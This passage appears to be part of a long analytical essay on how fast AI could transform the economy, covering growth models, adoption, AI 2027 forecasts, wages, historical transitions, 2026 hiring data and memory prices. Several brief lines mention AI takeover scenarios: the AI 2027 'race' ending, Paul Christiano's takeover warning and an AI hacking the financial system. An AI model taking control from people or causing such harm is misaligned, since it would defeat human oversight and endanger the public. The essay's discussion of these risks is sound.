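| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Binder uses the twentyfold figure to argue that a few human tasks would not prevent a sudden transition. A twentyfold rise is 4.3 doublings, which would take five to ten years at one doubling every 1.2 to 2.2 years. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

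His argument works if "one task in twenty" means one in twenty of the tasks people do now. It is weaker if the phrase means one in twenty of all tasks, because machines already do many of them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If people now do 19% of tasks and will always have to do 5%, moving everyone to that 5% would only multiply the labour available for it by 3.8. Many people would also need retraining. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

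### Weak links

Economists call such tasks weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones connect them to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slowly improving industries to take up a growing share of the economy. For example, farming shrank as a share of output as machines made food cheaper, so further improvements in farming now add little to total growth.

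In their model, machines take over a constant share θ of the remaining tasks each year. Workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and if investment keeps up, output per worker eventually grows at the rate

g = θ / (1 − σ)

With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives annual growth of 2%, close to the usual rate in rich countries. Automating 10% a year gives 20% growth. The same model can therefore produce a gradual or a sudden transition, depending on the rate of automation.

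Jones and Tonetti tried to measure that speed from historical data. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, productivity growth in American business up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little, because the other tasks would have held output back.

The same logic limits how much AI can add to output while it does only part of the work. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at a σ of 0.5, infinitely productive AI programmers would raise total output by only about 2%. If AI did all mental work infinitely well, and that work made up a third of the economy, output would rise by half at a σ of 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would rise by less than a fifth. These are the gains if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to manual jobs and did them as well as the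 existing manual workers, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be about 48%.

Jones and Tonetti ran their full model, in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation, with two sets of numbers. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% above the present trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster version starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the rate they take as normal, so the real economy has not followed it so far.

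The historical estimates are sensitive to errors in the data on automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". From its answers, they estimated that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If those answers put the pace of automation at twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

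*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will speed up only once machines do the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back overall output. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones still expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The dangers could come sooner than the benefits, because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could do great harm by hacking the financial system, long before it did much for growth.

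Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Binder counts physical output, such as steel and electricity, while Jones counts the value of everything people buy. A kindergarten that still needs human teachers holds back Jones's measure but not Binder's. Factories could therefore multiply their output while economic growth, as statisticians measure it, rose much less.

### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about growth by dividing work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. The paper assumes that AI could do any job given enough compute. Firms would therefore eventually automate all the bottlenecks, and the jobs left to people would not limit growth.

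In its simplest form, with every task a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the world's compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human workers and A converts compute into output. Once Q is much larger than H, output grows as fast as compute. If AI also does the scientific research, output grows faster than compute by a fixed factor, but there is still no infinite explosion unless compute itself explodes.

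Restrepo's figures can be used to estimate roughly when the world's AI compute would match that of all human brains. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, so eight billion brains perform about 10^26 to 10^28. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 10^22. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the recent pace of chip sales, AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years. At 1.5-fold, the likely pace if spending on AI levels off, it would take 22 to 34 years. Better software would shorten both periods.

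In the model, a shortage of chips could also make the transition smoother. If AI has the ability to do people's jobs but compute is scarce, firms first automate the jobs that need the least compute, and workers move gradually to others. If compute is plentiful and only the ability is missing, each breakthrough automates a job everywhere at once, and some workers suddenly lose income. The present memory shortage makes a gradual transition more likely, but fast progress in software works against this because one new method can allow firms to automate a whole occupation.

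*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* drops the assumption that AI can do all physical work. Suppose mental and physical work each have a weight of one half, and some essential physical tasks always need people. If compute grows 20% a year and the number and skill of workers stay the same, output grows 10% a year. This growth continues indefinitely at half the rate in Restrepo's model.

That result depends on σ being 1, which makes it fairly easy to replace physical work with mental work. With the lower values that Jones and Tonetti use, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which human productivity rises, which they put at 0.5% a year. The paper's dates for automating mental and physical work are also unreliable. Its example covers only about half a million full-time workers, and it treats an estimate of the world's computing power per second as a total for the year.

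### How quickly organisations change

A machine that can do a job has no effect on the economy until somebody uses it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

People who forecast a gradual transition use electricity as their main historical example. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, factories had gained little from electricity. Large gains came only after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Companies also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI system may have to learn much of it separately at each company.

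Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been flagging cases doctors already knew about. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop because developers could not risk many accidents along the way, whereas a program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself.

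The essay's figures on AI use are from August 2024, when about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Newer evidence is mixed.

Driverless cars and medicine mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Waymo's cars gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure. In Utah, an AI system began prescribing acne treatments in October. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review those for the next 400 after they are issued, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

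Software looks very different from driving and medicine. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software work was modest, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Programmers can usually test code before using it, so AI's mistakes do less harm than in those fields.

Spending on AI has also grown much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Annualised, that is still only about 0.06% of world output. Revenue also doesn't measure whether customers have reorganised their work to benefit from AI.

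Binder replies that slow adoption can only delay an industrial explosion, and that a few more years matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled staff than like cars or trains, because an employer can simply hand them a task. This is plausible for office work that one person can do alone, but less so for work in a hospital or on a power grid, where even a skilled newcomer needs a licence, other people's trust and access to equipment.

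In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their thesis should hold even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI system.

### Choosing to go slower

Governments and companies could also make the transition more gradual on purpose. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario also published proposals, including a plan called *AI 2040* (mentioned in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

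Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The faster development is, the more a fixed wait slows it. If a new generation takes six months to develop, the wait makes each cycle a third to a half longer, but if AI cut development to one month, it would make each cycle three to four times as long. Even so, ten such waits would add only 20 to 30 months, so a sudden transition would still take years rather than decades.

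Binder doubts that anyone could stop an industrial explosion altogether. If one American state banned the robots, factories would open in another, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. His argument is strongest for robots, which many countries could build. Frontier AI is easier to control because it needs chips that only a few factories make, and data centres large enough for outsiders to study by satellite.

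### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known description of a sudden transition is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. It predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in 2027 and develops into superintelligence within the year. The story then has two endings, a "race" ending in which people lose control of AI and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was the most likely year in their forecasts. Their median dates, by which they gave the forecast events an even chance of having happened, were later.

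Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have since checked their AI 2027 scenario against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised the estimate to about 75% of the predicted pace in July, and by August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%.

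AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that an AI able to replace all the human researchers at a leading company will arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. They changed their forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI perhaps caused 80% of the speed-up. They calculate that this puts the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario.

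METR's range for that estimate was 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and the estimate covers one company. At the low end, AI would have made only a small difference. A forecast that changes this much because of one uncertain number could easily change back. It is also about AI research, so it gives little indication of how soon a factory or a hospital would change.

The table compares the two scenarios, counting time from when AI can do all the coding at a leading company. *AI 2027* gives details only up to the end of 2027, so the later entries for physical output use Binder's model. Narayanan and Kapoor give no timetable, so their column is based on the history of electricity.

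| Time since AI took over coding | Sudden: *AI 2027* | Gradual: normal technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | AI is superintelligent and does its own research. Most streets, homes and factories look the same. | Programmers supervise AI. Other firms are testing it, and economic growth has barely changed. |
| 5 years | People have either lost control of AI or are using it to run a fast-growing robot industry. Electricity output has doubled. | Offices use AI widely. Hospitals, courts and transport authorities allow it one use at a time. |
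| 20 years | Physical output could be more than 300 times today's, unless heat, scarce inputs or political decisions stop growth first. | Many firms have reorganised around AI, and a growing part of people's work is controlling it. |

After one year, someone who did not work with computers might hardly notice which scenario they were living in.

### Fast mental work in a slow physical world

Each scenario could also be right about a different part of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this asymmetric acceleration. AI would speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because researchers can make progress there by reasoning or simulation. It would speed up particle physics and drug development less, because they need slow or expensive experiments.

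Mental work could change quickly even if the best AI systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They use the term cognitive industrialization for mental work becoming a cheap commodity, as manufactured goods did. Their examples of what AI can already do include producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and translating 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. Physical supply can take longer to expand, since a new copper mine often takes more than ten years to develop.

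Human decisions would not speed up to match faster technological change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happens in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Fixed schedules also cause delays. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

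The evidence from 2026 fits this mixed case better than either pure scenario. AI has transformed programming and is changing mathematics, while grid equipment takes years to arrive and regulators approve driverless cars road by road. By the weak-links arithmetic, this could continue for some time with little effect on total output, even if whole professions changed. How long it lasts depends mainly on how soon robots can do physical work. If that happens within a few years, the mixed case would be the first stage of a sudden transition.

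### Expert forecasts in late 2026

Several prominent AI researchers expect human-level AI within a few years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His definition of AGI is demanding because it requires the full range of human mental abilities.

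Forbes Australia reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, sees a high risk that AI will take over within three years. His warning is about control and doesn't give a date for AGI, but it assumes that very capable systems could arrive by 2029.

Legg and Hassabis know the technology from working on it, but their employer benefits when people expect rapid progress. None of these three forecasts includes a rate of economic growth.

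Forecasts of growth are much further apart. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates from 2024 for the following decade. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.7 points. After ten years, the economy would be about 1% larger than it would otherwise be under the first estimate and about 7% larger under the second. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level.

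| Forecast | Main assumption | Growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower version | Machines improve as they have across American business | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 28 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster version | All machines improve as fast as computers have | nearly 10% a year by 2040 | 7 years |
| Binder | Machines do all the work needed for physical production | 37–78% a year in physical output | 1.2–2.2 years |

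Forecasts of AI's abilities can be tested much sooner than forecasts of growth. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the researchers at a leading company, and by the end of 2027 it should be clear whether they are right. But in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, a future in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for about 75 years as one in which 3% of tasks always need people.

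## Jobs and pay at different speeds of change

If machines take over half the work in an occupation, the occupation ends up with half as many jobs whether the change takes one year or twenty. The speed of the change determines who bears the loss, and it also affects how far wages fall, because employers need time to build the equipment that makes the remaining workers more productive.

### Attrition and layoffs

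Suppose 1,000 people work in an occupation, and a tenth of them retire or move to other work each year. Employers have to hire 100 newcomers a year to keep the occupation the same size. The table shows what happens in the first year if they need fewer workers.

| Yearly fall in jobs | People who leave anyway | Newcomers hired | Layoffs | Years until half the jobs are gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
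| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | never |
| 5% | 100 | 50 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 100 | 0 | 400 | 1 |

A slow decline in an occupation mainly hurts people who have not yet started their careers, while a fast one mainly hurts those already in the job. If jobs fall 10% a year, employers don't have to lay anyone off, but they don't hire anyone either. By the time the occupation has halved, about 660 people who would have joined it have had to look for other work. If it halves in one year, employers lay off 400 people, or 40% of the workforce, but from the second year they can again hire about 50 people a year to replace those who leave.

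How soon layoffs begin varies widely between occupations. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts yearly staff turnover in American contact centres at 30% to 45%. At 30%, a company could halve its staff in two years by not replacing people who leave, without laying anyone off. The occupation as a whole couldn't shrink as fast without layoffs, because some people who leave one contact centre take jobs at another.

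Fewer people also quit when other jobs are hard to find. If only 6% of the 1,000 workers left each year, a 10% fall in jobs within one year would mean 40 layoffs. Fewer people are likely to quit if AI affects many office occupations at once, since a bookkeeper who might have moved into insurance would find that insurers had stopped hiring too.

### The race between automation and investment

Pay can collapse even if everyone keeps working. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which every product requires many tasks, and machines gradually take over more complex ones. Each newly automated task increases output, which raises pay by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes displaced workers into those tasks, which lowers pay.

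The table shows one of their examples, in which there are enough machines to do ten times as much work as all the people, and it is hard to replace one task with another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). Output and wages both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
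| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

Wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall 85% while machines learn the next 9% of tasks. The fall begins when there is too little work left that only people can do to keep everyone busy. People then compete with machines for the same tasks and earn only what a machine would earn for doing them. Workers whose pay had risen for decades would have little warning of the fall.

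Having more machines delays the collapse in wages. If there were enough machines to do a hundred times as much work as people, wages would not reach the floor until machines could do 99% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which eventually lowers wages, and investment, which raises them.

In a model with illustrative values, an economy close to full automation grows 18% a year. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow 2% a year, as in the weak-links model of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Wages grow fastest, at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. At 15%, investment can no longer keep up with automation, and wage growth drops to 6%. Wages collapse if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. These thresholds depend on how fast companies can build equipment. If the economy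 could grow only 6% a year, wages would collapse once machines took over more than 6% of the remaining tasks each year.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
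| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always need people | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Their starting values imply that wages after the collapse are about 36% of today's. In the two AGI scenarios, wages stay at that level. In the bout of automation, they rise again once there are enough machines to make human work scarce, but by then households have lived on about a third of their former pay for roughly six years.

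Limited natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh added to their model a fixed supply of land or minerals that receives 10% of all income, wages peaked after about ten years even under business as usual. After 25 years, workers earned no more than machines. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the supply can never grow, and the metals and energy sources most likely to run short have substitutes. Automating research improves the outlook for wages, because better technology raises the earnings of both people and machines.

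A shortage of chips would reduce the initial harm to workers, as in Restrepo's model. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall as companies add chips, then recover once machines do all the newly automated tasks and additional chips no longer displace workers.

In the model's 20-year scenario, a government that held back automation from year 14 could keep wages growing exponentially. The lost output would be small at first, but eventually the economy would produce only a tiny fraction of what full automation would allow.

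All these results probably understate the harm from sudden change. Workers in the main model are identical and can switch to a new task immediately, so nobody is unemployed or has to retrain. The model also has a single typical household that owns all the machines, so its total income keeps rising even when wages collapse, whereas most real households live mainly on their wages.

### Wages in early industrial Britain

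Britain went through something like this race during the Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared output per worker with inflation-adjusted wages.

| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen's explanation resembles Korinek and Suh's model. New technology increased the demand for machines and factories, so profits took a growing share of income and paid for more investment. Around the middle of the century, the stock of equipment caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to rise with output. The size of the earlier gap between wages and output depends on the wage records used. Gregory Clark's figures for building workers show larger wage gains before 1840 than the series Allen used.

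Even on Allen's figures, average wages stagnated rather than collapsed, but workers in some occupations did far worse. The number of handloom weavers in the cotton industry fell from about 240,000 in 1830 to about 43,000 in 1850, or 8% a year. That was slow enough for ordinary departures to account for much of the decline. But keeping the job did not protect weavers' incomes, because their weekly earnings had already fallen by more than half in money terms since the early 1800s.

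The pause also lasted about sixty years, longer than most working lives. A gradual transition can therefore leave a whole generation with little gain from economic growth.

### Chinese imports and American towns

National averages can hide sudden job losses, as they did during the surge in Chinese imports after 1990. American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010, or about 4% a year. If the decline had been spread evenly across factories, it would have required few layoffs. But many factories closed, and a closure lays off everyone at the factory even when the industry is shrinking slowly.

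In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas that had made the same goods as China with areas that had not. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, yearly wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government benefits rose by only about $58 per person.

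Economists had expected people to move to places with more jobs, but few did. In a 2021 follow-up, the three found that the import surge had levelled off around 2010, yet employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019. Local damage can therefore outlast its cause by almost a decade. Their method compares places with each other, so it can't measure the benefit of cheaper goods to the whole country.

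AI may spread job losses across more places, since almost every city has customer service and bookkeeping jobs. There may then be fewer places where most employers fail at once. But if every region loses the same kind of job, moving will not help workers much.

### Fast and slow reform after communism

The end of communism is the closest modern case of whole economies changing at different speeds. Poland freed most prices and opened its borders to trade in January 1990. Official output fell by about 18% in two years but returned to its 1989 level by 1996. Russia freed most prices in 1992 and privatised thousands of companies within a few years. Its output fell by about 40% and did not recover fully until the second half of the 2000s.

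Countries that reformed slowly had equally mixed results. Ukraine's official output fell by about 60% over the 1990s, while Uzbekistan's fell by only about a fifth. Countries' circumstances also differed. Poland had a private farming sector and was close to Western markets, Uzbekistan could export cotton and gold, and Russia and Ukraine lost supply chains that had run across the Soviet Union. The official figures exaggerate the falls because they missed much of the new private economy and had previously counted Soviet goods that nobody wanted.

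The effects on health were severe in some countries. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. In a 2009 study in *The Lancet*, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee linked mass privatisation to a 12.8% rise in death rates among working-age men. They suggested that people suffered stress and drank heavily because they had suddenly lost their jobs and the health care and other services that many state companies had provided.

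John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reanalysed the data and found that the link disappeared after modest changes to the method. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller offered another explanation in 2013. A Soviet campaign against alcohol had cut deaths in the late 1980s, and the regions where it had worked best later saw the largest increases in deaths, so the campaign may only have delayed many of the deaths of the early 1990s.

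A 2017 study of Russian industrial towns by Aytalina Azarova and colleagues supports Stuckler's side. Working-age men in towns that privatised quickly were 13% more likely to die than those in towns that did so slowly. This is better evidence than a comparison of countries, because all the towns had the same national laws and alcohol policy. But Poland, which introduced unemployment benefits at the same time as its reforms, also reformed quickly and had no lasting rise in deaths, so speed was at most one cause.

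### What the 2026 data show

So far, AI's effect on employment looks like the slow version of the attrition example. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

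Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people therefore have 19% fewer jobs in the exposed occupations than if employment there had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Employers created the gap by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. Young workers in every group became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the rest. Base pay has barely adjusted, unlike the handloom weavers' earnings.

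Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the AI, but was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. That pattern is hard to explain by interest rates or remote work.

The study does not prove that AI caused the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is too small to rule out chance. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons other than AI. But adjusting for the share of graduates could also hide part of AI's effect, if AI mainly replaces the textbook knowledge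 that young graduates bring to a job. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

French data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, a post published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively do not employ significantly fewer people than others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. In a survey of some 7,000 French companies, Genre and Parpais found that firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

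The evidence that AI is responsible is weaker in Canada. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew until December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not separate AI's influence from the after-effects of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Young Canadians have also had more trouble getting hired in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI cannot explain the whole decline.

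Even so, the type of adjustment is similar across countries. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019 mainly because unemployed people take longer to find work, not because more people lose their jobs. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report also found changes mainly in hiring.

Call centres are further along. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, and the latest quarter brought the steepest yearly fall so far. A decline of roughly 2% a year is far smaller than the industry's staff turnover, so employers could manage it entirely by hiring less.

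Workers who leave call centres do not always move to better jobs. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Many of those jobs are also exposed to AI, so some people may have to change jobs again.

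The Philippines, a centre of the industry, seems to contradict the global trend. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing there employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, though that figure covers IT and other business services as well as call centres. The worldwide decline also began in rich countries, so companies may be moving some of the remaining work to cheaper locations. This could protect Filipino jobs for a few years, until using AI costs less than employing people there.

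### How long help takes to arrive

Retraining takes a few weeks for a short course, three or four years for a nursing degree, and four to five years for an electrician's apprenticeship in the United States. The benefits also take time to appear. In *What Works?* (2018), David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes. On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment in the first year after they ended, but the gains were larger after two or three years.

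Unemployment insurance pays out sooner, but only for a limited time. Most American states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks, and Denmark pays for up to two years. Such schemes rely on a large majority of people staying in work. If benefits replace half of a person's pay and a tax on wages funds them, the tax rate has to be

t = 0.5u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of workers on benefits. At 4%, the tax is about 2% of wages. At 40%, it is 33%, and a government would probably have to tax profits instead.

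Governments can send money within weeks if they already know whom to pay. The US Congress approved emergency payments on 27 March 2020, and the first reached bank accounts about two weeks later. Britain announced its scheme to pay the wages of idle workers on 20 March and took the first claims a month later. Both measures were temporary and relied on existing tax records.

Permanent schemes usually take years to set up. The United States created unemployment insurance in 1935, but most states did not pay their first benefits until 1938 or later. In 2012, Britain passed the law for Universal Credit, which merged six benefits into one. It planned to finish the change in 2017 but was still moving people to the new system in 2025. Finland tested a basic income in 2017 and 2018 and published the full results in 2020.

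| Kind of help | Time needed | If AI transforms the economy in five years | If it takes several decades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency payments | 2–4 weeks | Arrive in time, but only as a stopgap | Rarely needed |
| Existing unemployment insurance | Weeks to start; lasts 6 months to 2 years | Runs out before many people find work | Covers the gap between jobs |
| Short course | Weeks to months | Can finish in time, but machines may soon do the new job too | Can be repeated when needed |
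| Degree or apprenticeship | 3–5 years | May finish after wages have collapsed | Pays off over many years |
| New national income scheme | 3–13 years | Probably too late unless the design exists already | Can start small and expand |

The outlook is better if AI takes over mental work quickly but physical work slowly. An office worker who lost a job in 2028 could qualify as an electrician by 2033, when data centres and power lines would probably still need people to build them. This would work only if robots could not do the job by then and enough employers were willing to take apprentices.

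*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that policy has to be adaptive because the possible paths for wages differ so much. One way to do this is to pass a law in advance that takes effect when economic data meet a set condition. The United States already has such a rule, which adds 13 or 20 weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. It would help workers after mass layoffs, but it would do little about the pattern of 2026, because most graduates looking for their first job have not worked enough to claim unemployment insurance.

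## Prices and living standards during a rapid build-out

How much a household can buy depends on prices as well as pay. If machines could do all the work of production, most manufactured goods should eventually become very cheap. But Binder expects them to become more expensive first, because building robot factories would take steel, electricity and workers that are also needed to produce the things households buy.

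### Why prices could rise before they fall

Once AI could do people's jobs, an automated factory would be extremely profitable. Binder argues that investors would then outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Materials that now go into consumer goods or replacements for worn-out equipment would go into robots, factories and chips. Higher prices would also bring idle factories back into use, and factories might employ more people for a while.

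Suppose a town's builders can finish 100 homes a year, and investors hire a fifth of them to build factories. The remaining builders can finish only 80 homes. If buyers want 0.5% fewer homes for every 1% rise in price, the price has to multiply by

(80/100)^(−1/0.5) = 1.56

before demand falls to 80. That is a rise of 56%. If demand were twice as sensitive to price, the rise would be 25%. The price would come down again once the town had trained more builders or bought robots that could build.

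In Binder's model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, several industries start out selling consumers everything that other businesses don't need, so they cannot expand and supply consumers with more at the same time. When Binder lets consumption grow, he has to start that growth a year late. Reinvesting 60–80% of output keeps living standards lower at first than reinvesting less, but it allows more consumption within a few years. The model tracks quantities, not prices, so it doesn't estimate how much prices would rise.

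### The memory shortage of 2026

The shortage of memory that limits AI chips has also raised consumer prices, broadly in line with Binder's argument. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make over 90% of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and AI servers. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a July 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that all three have expanded production of high-bandwidth memory for AI. It cites a projection that data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output this year.

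The market research firm IDC reported in August that memory costs had risen more than 300% in a year. Its *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecasts an average phone price of $581, up 27.6%. Cheap phones are disappearing fastest. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones costing under $100 in 2025, but shipments of these phones in the second quarter of 2026 were almost 60% lower than a year earlier.

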